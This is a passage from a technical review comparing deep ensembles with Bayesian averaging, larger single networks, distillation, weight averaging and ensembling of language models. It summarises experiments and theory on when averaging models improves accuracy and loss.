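Wilson and Izmailov base part of their argument on what happens with more data. If the data eventually single out one function, every member of a deep ensemble should learn it, so the ensemble collapses to a single explanation, as the Bayesian average does. Stacking can instead keep a mixture.

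They also compared the methods on a small regression problem, using 200 HMC chains as a near-exact reference. An ensemble of 50 networks gave uncertain predictions in roughly the right places, including the gaps between clusters of data, where variational inference gave far too little uncertainty. Adding networks moved the ensemble's predictions closer to the reference, but adding draws from the variational approximation made almost no difference because they all came from around one solution.

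But a deep ensemble doesn't necessarily converge to the Bayesian average as it grows. Suppose half of all random starts lead to region A and half to region B, but A contains only 10% of the posterior probability. The Bayesian average gives A's predictions a weight of 0.1, while a deep ensemble gives them about 0.5, however many members it has. Each member is also trained to near a local minimum of the loss, so it fits the training data more closely than a typical posterior sample does.

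Izmailov and colleagues found that a deep ensemble chose the same class as the HMC average on 91.5% of CIFAR-10 test images, and variational inference did so on 88.8%. The best agreement one could expect was about 94%, the rate at which one HMC chain agreed with the other two, so the ensemble closed about half of the gap between variational inference and that limit. Balabanov and colleagues measured a much lower agreement of 71% on CIFAR-100.

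These results support Wilson and Izmailov's narrower claim that a deep ensemble can come closer to the Bayesian average than a method that explores one basin. They don't support treating the ensemble and the Bayesian average as interchangeable. On corrupted images, the ensemble beat the HMC average partly because it departed from the posterior. The ImageNet gains are therefore strong evidence for averaging separately trained networks, but only indirect evidence for weighting parameter settings by posterior probability.

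## Can a single network match the average?

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many parameters as one of its members and takes about ten times as much computation to train and run. Its higher accuracy may therefore come from its size and have little to do with epistemic uncertainty. To test this, researchers have to compare the ensemble with a single larger network instead of with one of its members.

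### One larger network

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, made this comparison on photographs. They trained five copies each of ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three designs on ImageNet, and built most of their ensembles from four copies. In their closest match, four ResNet-18 networks together classified 94.26% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and one wider network, WideResNet-18-4, classified 94.28%. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way, the ensemble scored 86.10% and the wider network 86.26%.

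The ensemble and the wide network also improved on largely the same images. For each image, Abe and colleagues measured how much each model reduced the squared error of the predicted probabilities, compared with one ResNet-18. The two models' gains had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Some correlation is inevitable, because both models have more room to improve on images that the ResNet-18 got badly wrong. But their gains were about as similar as those of two equally accurate ensembles.

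For squared error, an ensemble's gain over its average member equals the spread of its members' predictions, so the small networks tended to disagree on the images where a larger network would also do better. Their disagreement may therefore come partly from their limited size, not only from limited data.

The single network and the ensemble in this comparison have similar accuracy but different sizes. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) describes the large network as four times as wide as one ResNet-18. Since the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, the large network would have about sixteen times as many parameters as one ResNet-18, or four times as many as the whole ensemble. Abe and colleagues also acknowledge that a single network that matches an ensemble isn't always easy to train,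 and they still call ensembling a reliable way to improve performance.

Their results on shifted data cover many more networks, including 137 trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 on ImageNet for earlier studies. Among single networks, accuracy on the original test set largely predicts accuracy on a shifted one. The relationship was almost the same for ensembles, so an ensemble that is right on 94% of familiar images does about as well on unfamiliar ones as a single network that is right on 94%. Ensembles still beat their own members on shifted data, but a single network as accurate as the ensemble on familiar images would be expected to beat those members too. The relationship was less regular on heavily corrupted images, although the results for ensembles and single networks still overlapped.

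Abe and colleagues also tested whether ensemble members disagree more on unfamiliar images, as samples from a posterior should. The members did disagree more, but only because each was less certain about those images. At the same level of individual uncertainty, they disagreed about as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones. An exact Bayesian method, tested on a small regression problem, did show extra disagreement on unfamiliar inputs. This difference is further evidence that the members of a deep ensemble are not true posterior samples.

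### One budget, split between several networks

*Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov, 2020) compared a single network with an ensemble that had about the same total number of parameters. On CIFAR-100, a standard WideResNet with 36.8 million parameters reached 80.60% accuracy, while an ensemble of sixteen networks a quarter as wide reached 82.52%, making about a tenth fewer errors.

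In tests by Ashukha and colleagues, an ensemble of five full-size WideResNets gained 2.8 points over a single one, using five times the parameters. The split ensemble gained 1.9 points with no extra parameters. The two studies trained their networks differently, but the comparison suggests that much of an ensemble's gain doesn't depend on having more parameters.

Chirkova and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each network size, and the advantage remained when they repeated the tuning with a different search method. Splitting also helped with another type of image network and with a translation network. A single network did better only at the smallest budgets. Widening a network improves it a lot when it is very small, but only slightly when it is large. Once a network is hardly better than a network half its size, averaging two of the smaller ones can easily beat it.

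In a follow-up, Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, derived how fast the gain shrinks as an ensemble grows. Suppose that, across random starts, the probability a network gives to the true class of an image has mean μ and standard deviation σ. When n is large, the expected log loss of an average over n networks is approximately

−ln μ + σ²/(2μ²n)

Adding networks reduces only the second term. If μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.2, that term is 0.0031 for ten networks and 0.0016 for twenty. The measured losses followed a similar curve. Using just six trained networks of each size, Lobacheva and colleagues usually predicted the best split of a budget, or came within one step of it on their grid of ensemble sizes.

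Other comparisons fix the amount of computation instead. Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations needed for a prediction in *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (2020). On CIFAR-10, eight narrow WideResNets matched the 95% accuracy of a much wider one, using 80 million operations instead of 150 million. On ImageNet, an ensemble of two medium-sized networks, EfficientNet-b3, was more accurate than a single network of the next size up and used fewer operations. But ensembles of the smallest size, b0, were less efficient than a single b1. *Wisdom of Committees* (2020) reports the same pattern on ImageNet, and also that an ensemble often takes much less computation to train than an equally accurate single network.

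Size alone therefore doesn't explain the gains of ensembles. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that larger language models overfit sooner, while adding ensemble members usually reduces overfitting.

An ensemble's members have to differ from each other. In BatchEnsemble, all the members share one large set of weights, and each member adjusts them with a few parameters of its own. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need 1.008 million. But *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) finds that the ensemble shows little epistemic uncertainty and performs almost the same as one network.

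### When many small models equal one wide model

Dern and colleagues prove that, for a simplified kind of network, averaging infinitely many networks gives the same prediction at every input as a single infinitely wide one. These networks, called random-feature models, have one hidden layer whose weights keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the output weights. The result applies when each averaged network has more hidden units, or features, than there are training examples. Many choices of output weights then fit the data exactly, and training picks the smallest.

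A case with one training example shows why. Suppose the training input is (1, 0) with answer 1, and the new input is (1, 1). Each feature multiplies the first coordinate by a random number a and the second by a random number b, both drawn from a standard bell curve, and adds the results. Its value is then a on the training input and a + b on the new one. The smallest output weights that fit the training example give the prediction

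1 + Σab / Σa²

where the sums run over the features. The second term is positive as often as it is negative, so it averages to zero over many small models, and their average prediction is 1. In a single model with a huge number of features, the second term is itself close to zero, so this model also predicts 1.

The two are also close when the total number of features is finite. With D features, the second term has variance 1/(D − 2). Averaging ten models with 12 features each reduces this variance to 0.0100, while one model with all 120 features has a variance of 0.0085. In Dern and colleagues' experiments with small neural networks on California house prices, ensembles also predicted about as well as single networks with the same total number of parameters.

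The infinitely wide model's prediction is also the average prediction of Gaussian process regression with a matching prior and no noise. The single model matches the average in this case because its prediction is already a Bayesian average over functions, so this theorem doesn't show that averaging is useless.

The theorem assumes regression, fixed features, more features than training examples and no weight penalty. With a small penalty, the two predictions differ by at most an amount proportional to the penalty. The theorem doesn't cover models with fewer features than examples, where averaging acts like an extra weight penalty and an ensemble can differ clearly from a wide model. It also doesn't cover classification or networks that learn their features, so it doesn't apply directly to the image classifiers above.

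*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) reaches a stronger conclusion for the same kind of model, using an approximation that is accurate when there are many features and examples. If the weight penalty is optimal and the total number of features is fixed, one large model always has a lower squared error than an ensemble. Averaging K models divides the variance caused by their random features by K, but one model K times as large can reduce it further because the best penalty changes with the model's size.

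However, sixteen narrow WideResNets beat one wide one, so deep networks don't always follow this rule. Ruben and colleagues conclude that any exceptions must come from poor tuning or from how deep networks learn features. Since the advantage remained under two methods of tuning, learned features seem the more likely explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li's theory of why ensembles work also relies mainly on them.

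### Teaching one network the average

If the average is more accurate, a single network can learn to imitate it. In distillation, researchers train a new network, the student, to reproduce the probabilities of a teacher, which can be an ensemble. The student then makes predictions alone. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, use a common form of the training loss for language models:

(1 − α) × (log loss on the true label) + αT² × KL(teacher, student)

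KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and α sets how much weight the teacher gets. The temperature T divides the raw scores of both networks before the comparison, as in temperature scaling. Suppose the teacher ensemble gives a photograph probabilities of 0.90 for "car", 0.09 for "truck" and 0.01 for "cat". At T = 2 these become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The student can learn from the label only that the photograph shows a car, but the teacher's probabilities also show that it looks more like a truck than a cat.

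Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) tested the method on speech recognition in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A single network classified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly, and an ensemble of ten classified 61.1%. Another network the same size as the first, trained to imitate the ensemble, reached 60.8%, keeping most of the gain.

In *Bayesian Dark Knowledge* (Korattikara and colleagues, 2015), a sampler drew parameter settings from an approximate posterior while a single student network learned to match their average prediction. On handwritten digits, the error rate was 1.54% for an ordinarily trained network, 1.27% for the sampled average and 1.31% for the student.

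Allen-Zhu and Li's theory may explain why this works. A network trained on labels tends to learn only one of a class's two features, but an ensemble's probabilities depend on both. For example, if a car's headlights look slightly like a cat's eyes, the members that rely on headlights raise the probability of "cat", and the student can match that only by learning about headlights. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, in their setting, a single student can be nearly as accurate as the ensemble.

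Training a student still requires the computation to train its teacher, and the student loses information about uncertainty. If a student learns only that the average prediction is 50%, its output doesn't show whether every member predicted 50% or their predictions differed.

### Averaging the weights themselves

A simpler way to get one network from several is to average their weights. This approximates averaging their predictions only if those weights are close together. Suppose two networks have weights w̄ + d and w̄ − d. When d is small, the prediction at the average weight, w̄, differs from the average of the two predictions by about half the prediction's curvature times d². The same effect separates a plug-in prediction from the Bayesian average. For example, if the prediction is exp(w), weights of 0.1 and −0.1 average to 0, which gives a prediction of 1, close to their average prediction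 of 1.005. Weights of 2 and −2 also average to 0, but their average prediction is 3.76.

Separately trained networks usually have very different weights, and averaging those weights can fail even when the networks make identical predictions. For example, a network can have two hidden units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If their input weights are 1 and −1, and their output weights are also 1 and −1, the network returns its input unchanged. Swapping the two units gives a second network that does the same. But averaging the two networks' weights makes every weight zero, so the averaged network always returns 0.

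Researchers therefore average weights that share much of their training. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) introduced stochastic weight averaging, which keeps the learning rate fairly high late in training and averages the weights reached during that period. SWAG centres its bell curve on this average, so the part of MultiSWAG's gain that came from these centres came from weight averaging.

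*Model soups* (Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) fine-tunes one pre-trained network several times with different training settings and averages the resulting weights. In one ImageNet experiment, the best single network reached 80.4% accuracy, and averaging the weights of all the networks gave 80.0%. Adding a network to the average only if it did not lower accuracy on held-out data gave 81.0%. Averaging predictions instead of weights, with networks selected in a similar way, gave 81.9%.

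Networks whose weights are close enough to average also tend to make similar predictions, which limits the gain from averaging. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues find the same trade-off in language models, where ensemble members that share more of their training disagree less.

### Whether averaging is cheap, and whether ignoring alternatives costs accuracy

The objection about size combines the claim that averaging is the most efficient way to gain accuracy with the claim that a network loses accuracy by ignoring alternative explanations of its data. If a student matches its ensemble, the first claim is weaker, because nobody needs to run ten networks to get the ensemble's accuracy. The second is unaffected, because the student learned its better answers from an average over ten networks. In the speech experiment, the student was the same size as the ordinary network, so its higher accuracy did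 not come from extra parameters.

However, part of a student's gain may come from learning from probabilities instead of labels. Mandal and colleagues cite experiments in which each new network learned from the previous network's full predictions and often outperformed it. Comparing a student of an ensemble with a student of a single network would better isolate the effect of averaging.

A larger network trained only on labels is a harder case for the second claim, because its training involved no explicit averaging. The WideResNet that matched four ResNet-18 networks shows that greater width can correct many of the mistakes that averaging corrects, but averaging several WideResNets of that size might still improve on one. Ashukha and colleagues tested this with even larger WideResNets, and an average of five made 14% fewer errors than one. The gain may shrink in very wide networks. Lobacheva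 and colleagues found that ensembling reduced log loss less for their widest WideResNets, though they suspected that those networks needed stronger regularisation.

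## Does averaging improve language models?

A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its training loss is the log loss on the next token, so pre-training (the main training run, on general text) is a classification problem with tens of thousands of classes and an enormous number of examples. So much data may leave little uncertainty about the parameters, in which case averaging would help little. But *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold. Developers who run out of new text will need another use for the extra compute, and one option is to train several models and average them.

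### When the text runs out

Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text but put no limit on compute. They first tried the usual remedies, which are to repeat the text and enlarge the model. Both eventually led to overfitting, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. A much stronger penalty on large weights, about 30 times the usual setting for the largest models, solved the problem. When they tuned the penalty, the learning rate and the number of passes through the text for each model size, the loss fell steadily and closely followed

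3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. If this formula holds, no single model trained this way gets below 3.43, however large it is.

They then trained several models of 300 million parameters from different random starts, with the text in different orders, and averaged their outputs. As they added models, the loss fell towards 3.34. Averaging three models, with 900 million parameters in total, gave a lower loss than the limit for a single model of any size.

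The best training settings for a single model differ from the best settings for a member of an ensemble. Doubling the number of passes over the data and halving the weight penalty made each member overfit, with a loss of 3.71 compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size. But the loss that the ensemble approaches as members are added fell from 3.34 to 3.27, and eight such members together reached 3.32. The spread (the members' average loss minus the ensemble's) was about 0.39, but the gain over a well-tuned single model was only 0.25.

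| Recipe | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|
| One model, usual weight penalty | 3.75 |
| One ever larger model, tuned penalty | 3.43 |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Ever more and ever larger models | 3.17 |

A loss of 3.75 corresponds to a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 2.4% for the correct token, and a loss of 3.17 corresponds to 4.2%. Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last row. They got that figure by extrapolating twice, to infinitely many members and to infinitely large ones, and they call such limits rough estimates. Their best actual ensemble, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, did as well as the usual recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. They found similar savings in text with up to 1.6 billion tokens.

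The members also have to be large enough. Even an unlimited number of models with 150 million parameters would not reach the single-model limit of 3.43.

### How these ensembles differ from the Bayesian average

Kim and colleagues average the members' logits (raw scores) with equal weights and then turn the result into probabilities. The Bayesian average is taken over the members' probabilities, weighted by the posterior, and both differences can affect the predictions.

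Suppose two equally weighted models predict the next word. The first gives "north" a probability of 0.80, "east" 0.19 and "south" 0.01. The second gives them 0.01, 0.39 and 0.60. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.41, 0.29 and 0.31, so the best guess is "north". Averaging the logits gives 0.20, 0.62 and 0.18, so the best guess is "east". One very low probability nearly rules a word out when logits are averaged, whereas a high probability from one model can be enough to make a word the best guess when probabilities are averaged.

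If exactly one of the two models is right, and they are equally likely to be right, "north" is the better guess. The Bayesian argument for averaging covers only this case. If both models are instead noisy versions of a better one, with errors in their logits that tend to cancel, "east" may be better.

Equal weights are also very different from the posterior weights that a short list of models would get. If one of eight members had an average training loss just 0.001 per token lower than another's, its total loss over 200 million tokens would be 200,000 lower. With equal prior weights, its posterior weight would be e^200,000 times as large, and the average would effectively use only one model. Equal weights make more sense if each member represents a whole region of parameter space, but nobody has checked that these regions contain similar amounts of posterior probability.

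However, the gains do not seem to depend on averaging logits. Mandal and colleagues averaged probabilities, with weights fitted to held-out text, and also found a clear improvement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the gains from both kinds of averaging change with model size in a similar way.

### From lower loss to more correct answers

Averaging can lower the log loss without changing any of the model's best guesses, so these results don't show whether the ensembles answer more questions correctly. Kim and colleagues tested this on three sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Easy and SciQ, which cover science, and PIQA, which covers everyday physical reasoning. They chose their recipes by loss before looking at these scores.

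Their best ensemble beat the best single model trained with the usual weight penalty by more than 9% on average. Much of that difference comes from the stronger penalty, though, and not from averaging. Comparisons with well-regularised single models are more informative:

| Model | Total parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, tuned penalty | 1.4 billion | 60.7% |
| Five models of 300 million | 1.5 billion | 63.0% |
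| Five models of 600 million | 3 billion | 63.5% |
| Five models of 1.4 billion | 7 billion | 64.4% |
| One model trained on an ensemble's text | 300 million | 62.2% |
| One model trained on a single model's text | 300 million | 60.5% |

The largest ensemble beats the best single model by 3.7 percentage points, which removes about one error in eleven. The first two rows give the fairest comparison because their total sizes are almost equal, and there the ensemble is ahead by 2.3 points. Each average has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

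The last two rows come from distillation. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight models and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original text. The new model reached a loss of 3.36 and kept 83% of the ensemble's gain over the best ordinary model of that size. It was also more accurate than the single model with 1.4 billion parameters.

Training a student on text from a single model helps separate the effect of the ensemble from the effect of distillation. With a teacher whose loss was 3.71, the student reached a loss of 3.43. So about two thirds of the improvement over the best ordinary 300-million-parameter model, 0.14 out of 0.21, came without an ensemble. The ensemble adds the remaining 0.07 and about 1.7 points of accuracy. The comparison isn't exact, because the ensemble's student trained on 33 billion tokens, counting repeats,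 and the other student trained on 13 billion.

The original text was an essential part of the mixture. In a separate comparison, a student trained only on the single model's text had a loss of 4.07, worse than its teacher's. Kim and colleagues also cite Allen-Zhu and Li's interpretation of this kind of self-distillation as an implicit average of the teacher and the student. If that interpretation is right, averaging also explains part of the first two thirds.

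### Why repeated passes favour ensembles

Several papers from 2026 examine why ensembles do so well on repeated text and when they are worth their compute. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, start with how errors combine. For one input, let S be the expected squared error of one model and let C be the expected product of the errors of two different models. Squaring the average error of K models gives K squared errors and K(K − 1) products, all divided by K², so the ensemble's expected squared error is

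C + (S − C)/K

For example, if S = 0.5 and C = 0.3, averaging four models gives an error of 0.35, and averaging more can't bring it below 0.3. C contains the errors that the models share, including those from training on the same data.

Yang and colleagues then calculate how S and C change during training in random-feature models, simplified networks in which training adjusts only the output weights. The models have as many features as training examples and no weight penalty. Late in training, S grows roughly as the square root of the training time, while C stays bounded. Averaging divides S, the growing part of the error, by K, so an ensemble can keep learning from the same data after a single model should have stopped.

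Their experiments with language models show the same pattern. Single models with 85 million parameters, trained on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text, did best after 9 to 14 passes through the data and then got worse. Ensembles reached their best loss later and then got worse more slowly. The fitted curve implies that four models should train for about 45% more passes than one. With equal training budgets, ensembles of four had losses 0.12 to 0.20 lower than wider or deeper single models.

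These models had no weight penalty. That probably handicapped the larger single models, since larger models need a stronger penalty, as Kim and colleagues found. Ruben and colleagues proved that for similar models, one large model beats an ensemble when the penalty is optimal. This theory does not contradict their result, because it describes models with no penalty.

### When a second model is worth the compute

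Baron and colleagues tuned the weight penalty and treated ensemble size as one more thing to buy with a fixed budget. They fitted a formula for the loss in which adding members reduces it by

G × (1 − 1/M)^μ

where M is the number of members, μ is a fitted exponent, and G is the largest possible gain for a given model size, amount of text and number of passes. If the members' errors were independent random noise, μ would be about 1, so two members would achieve half of the possible gain and four would achieve three quarters.

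They used 110 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of passes through it to work out how the weight penalty and learning rate should change with scale, then tested their predictions with up to twelve times as much compute. With 100 million tokens of text, the earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and using more compute raised the loss. The new recipe reached 3.27 with the same compute and less than 3.20 with 10²⁰ operations.

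One rule of thumb is that a second ensemble member becomes worthwhile at about 14,000 × U^1.9 operations, where U is the number of distinct tokens. For 100 million tokens, this is about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. By that rule, the improvement at 10¹⁹ operations comes mainly from better settings, and ensembling becomes useful only at larger budgets.

This threshold is very high by ordinary standards. A common guideline for efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter, so 100 million tokens would suit a model of 5 million parameters, which takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations to train. Ensembling becomes worthwhile at about 7,000 times that many operations. Baron and colleagues fitted the rule on at most 400 million tokens, so it may not hold for the trillions of tokens used to train commercial models. But it suggests that averaging separate models is worthwhile when compute is plentiful relative to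 text, and that a developer with unused text should train on it first.

### Snapshots of one run

Training every member from scratch is wasteful because each one has to learn the basics of the language separately. Mandal and colleagues instead save many snapshots of one or two long runs. As in snapshot ensembling, they raise and lower the learning rate in cycles and save the model at the end of each cycle. Each cycle lasts two passes through the text. After a warm-up, each new snapshot also learns from the previous snapshot's predictions. Finally, they fit weights for the snapshots on held-out text, much as stacking does.

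They tested this on a model with 1.8 billion parameters and 100 million tokens. The comparison was an ensemble of eight separate models, each trained for 32 passes, or 256 in total:

| Method | Total passes | Log loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models | 256 | 3.048 | 64.4% |
| Snapshots of two runs | 256 | 3.003 | 65.7% |
| Snapshots of five runs | 960 | 2.987 | 66.0% |

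The snapshots matched the eight separate models after only about 56 passes, or 67 when the ensemble was limited to eight snapshots. At 256 passes, average accuracy on the three sets of questions that Kim and colleagues used was also 1.3 points higher, but the accuracy on each set has a standard error of about 1 point, so part of the increase could be due to chance.

Part of the gain came from better individual snapshots rather than more varied ones. Without the step in which snapshots learn from one another, the loss at 256 passes was 3.028. That step makes neighbouring snapshots more alike, which alone would weaken the ensemble, but the individual snapshots improve more than enough to compensate. The fitted weights, by contrast, favoured variety over individual quality. When the ensemble could keep only eight snapshots, just two of the eight with the lowest individual losses were among those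 with the highest weights. The other highly weighted snapshots were individually worse but corrected mistakes that the rest made.

With a small budget, splitting the compute among separate models works less well than training one. With four passes in total, one model reached a loss of 3.365, two models with two passes each reached 3.501, and four models with one pass each reached 3.687. The lowest loss, 3.326, came from training one model for three passes and saving four snapshots during the fourth.

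### Ensembles and synthetic text

Another way to use spare compute is to generate more text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used an existing 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite each web document up to 32 times. Adding the rewritten versions lowered a 300-million-parameter model's loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, as much as having 1.48 times the original text would. A second method lengthened each document by inserting generated reasoning that leads from one part to the next. This lowered the loss as much as having 1.80 times the original text would, and improved accuracy on the same three sets of questions by 9%.

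The benefits of both methods add to those of ensembling, but the benefits of training a model on its own output (self-distillation) do not. This would make sense if self-distillation and ensembling correct some of the same errors, while rewriting adds new material. That material may include knowledge from the much larger model that did the rewriting, although the paper gives reasons to think this is not the whole explanation.

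### Errors that every member shares

All these experiments used small models and very little text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the gain from averaging as models grow, using 72 comparisons between publicly available models and 35 between small models that they trained themselves. They divide a language model's average loss into three parts:

- the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect model because text is partly unpredictable
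- the spread, which averaging recovers
- the shared loss, which remains after averaging because all the members make the same errors

Likewise, the Bayesian average can correct an error only if the plausible parameter settings give different predictions there. If models of a given size are too small to learn some pattern, all the settings miss it, and so does their average. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also count this shared loss as epistemic uncertainty, because a larger model could reduce it, but it can't be detected by comparing the settings' predictions.

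The spread and the shared loss both shrink as a power of model size N, but the spread shrinks more slowly. In one family of models that differ only in their random seeds, the spread is proportional to N^(−0.162) and the shared loss to N^(−0.240). Making the models ten times as large therefore reduces the spread by 31% and the shared loss by 42%. If the spread started at 20% of the reducible loss, it would be 23% after a tenfold increase in size and 26% after a hundredfold increase.

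As models grow, averaging lowers the loss by a smaller absolute amount but removes a larger share of the loss that any improvement could remove. The measured decline in the spread doesn't rely on an estimate of the irreducible loss, but the exact shares do, and nobody can measure that loss directly.

An ensemble beats one larger model that uses the same total resources if its spread, the disagreement among its members, is greater than the improvement from the extra size. As models grow, that improvement shrinks faster than the spread. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prove that if both trends continue, ensembles must do better beyond some size. On ordinary text, most ensembles still had a higher loss than the larger single models, though the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. On specialised text such as chess games, chemical formulas and mathematical proofs, where members can disagree several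 times as much, some ensembles already had a lower loss.

The size at which ensembles overtake single models is hard to predict. The formula for it raises a ratio of fitted coefficients to the power 1/(α − γ), where α describes how fast the loss falls with size and γ describes how fast the spread falls. With α = 0.253 and γ = 0.162, the exponent is about 11, so a 10% error in the ratio changes the predicted size by a factor of almost three.

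These results seem to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, who found that ensembles of models with 300 million parameters already outperformed larger single models. But those models had less than one distinct token of training text per parameter, so making a single model larger soon stopped helping. When text is plentiful, a single model keeps improving as it gets larger, which makes it harder for an ensemble to outperform.

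Training the members to disagree more does not help either. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a reward for diversity to the training loss, disagreement increased at every model size, but the individual members got worse by nearly as much.

### Members that share their early training

Training several large language models from the beginning is extremely expensive. A cheaper method, late branching, trains one model part of the way and then continues it several times with the remaining text in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested how much disagreement this preserves, using small models that predict text one byte at a time. If the members share a fraction s of their training, the share of the spread that they lose is about

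0.857 × s^0.445

| Shared part of training | Spread lost |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 82% |

Even a short shared start therefore reduces the benefit of averaging. This agrees with earlier work on image networks, where copies that shared the early part of training ended up in the same region of low loss. It also suggests why methods such as SWAG, which draws its samples from the end of a single run, tend to gain less than separately trained networks. The snapshots of Mandal and colleagues have the same weakness in principle, but their high learning rates push the model away from each solution, and their ensembles can include many more members.

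Members that differ only in their fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) share all their pre-training. Developers often fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small corrections to a number of weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a rank-8 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the two thin matrices together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as the original.

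Ravanbakhsh and colleagues started pairs of LoRA models from a checkpoint 62.5% of the way through training. These had a quarter to half the spread of full pairs, which continued from the same checkpoint with all their weights free to change. The formula for late branching implies that full pairs keep about 30% of the spread of independent models, so the LoRA pairs keep about 8% to 15%. LoRA corrections of much higher rank improved the individual models, but the pairs still had less than half the spread of full pairs.

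### Bayesian fine-tuning

Most Bayesian methods for language models work in this restricted space, because a posterior over a few million LoRA weights is far easier to handle than one over billions. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Laplace-LoRA, which fine-tunes the LoRA weights in the ordinary way, fits a bell curve around the result, and averages the predictions of a linearised model over that curve. BLoB instead learns the centre and width of the bell curve together during fine-tuning. Newer methods include C-LoRA (2025), which lets the uncertainty vary with the input, and Bayesian-LoRA (2026).

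Laplace-LoRA averages a linearised model over a bell curve centred on the trained weights. When a question has two possible answers, this averaging therefore cannot change which one the model predicts. With more possible answers, the effect on accuracy is likely to be small.

In published results, Laplace-LoRA makes language models much better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning does, with similar accuracy. BLoB also improves calibration far more than accuracy. Better calibration is useful because fine-tuning on a small data set tends to make language models overconfident. But these results give little support to the claim that averaging produces more correct answers.

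Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite *LoRA-Ensemble* (2026), which reports that ensembles of LoRA models have good diversity and calibration in classification. They point out that it compares these ensembles with others that share one pre-trained network, not with ensembles of independently pre-trained networks. Models built on the same pre-trained network inherit its errors, and averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share.

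Sharing the pre-training does not always make averaging useless for accuracy. Kim and colleagues took one pre-trained model, Llama 3.2 3B, and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, with all its weights free to change. They repeated this with different random seeds and averaged the resulting models:

| Test | One model | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44.1% | 49.3% | 51.8% | 53.0% |
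| MATH (competition problems) | 19.7% | 21.8% | 23.0% | 23.5% |
| MathQA (multiple choice) | 42.6% | 45.1% | 46.1% | 45.3% |
| Average | 35.8% | 38.8% | 40.4% | 40.6% |

Eight models together scored 4.8 points higher than one. They also beat a single model that was trained on all 73 billion tokens of that text and averaged 39.2%, although its settings were tuned less carefully.

The gain is surprisingly large for models that share all of their pre-training. This is probably partly because the new text was specialised and left the models more room to disagree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that ensemble members can disagree several times as much on specialised text. The form of the answers may matter too. On GSM8K, a model writes a solution of many tokens, and a single wrong token can spoil it, so slightly better predictions can change the final answer. Averaging eight models gained 8.9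 points on GSM8K but 2.7 on MathQA, where the model only chooses among given answers.

The eight models' weights were also similar enough to be averaged into a single model. That model had an average accuracy of 41.3%, slightly better than averaging the eight models' predictions, and took no more computation to run than one of the eight. Averaging weights failed for models that Kim and colleagues had pre-trained separately. Averaging the weights of two of those models gave an accuracy of 35.4% on the three sets of multiple-choice questions, close to random guessing.
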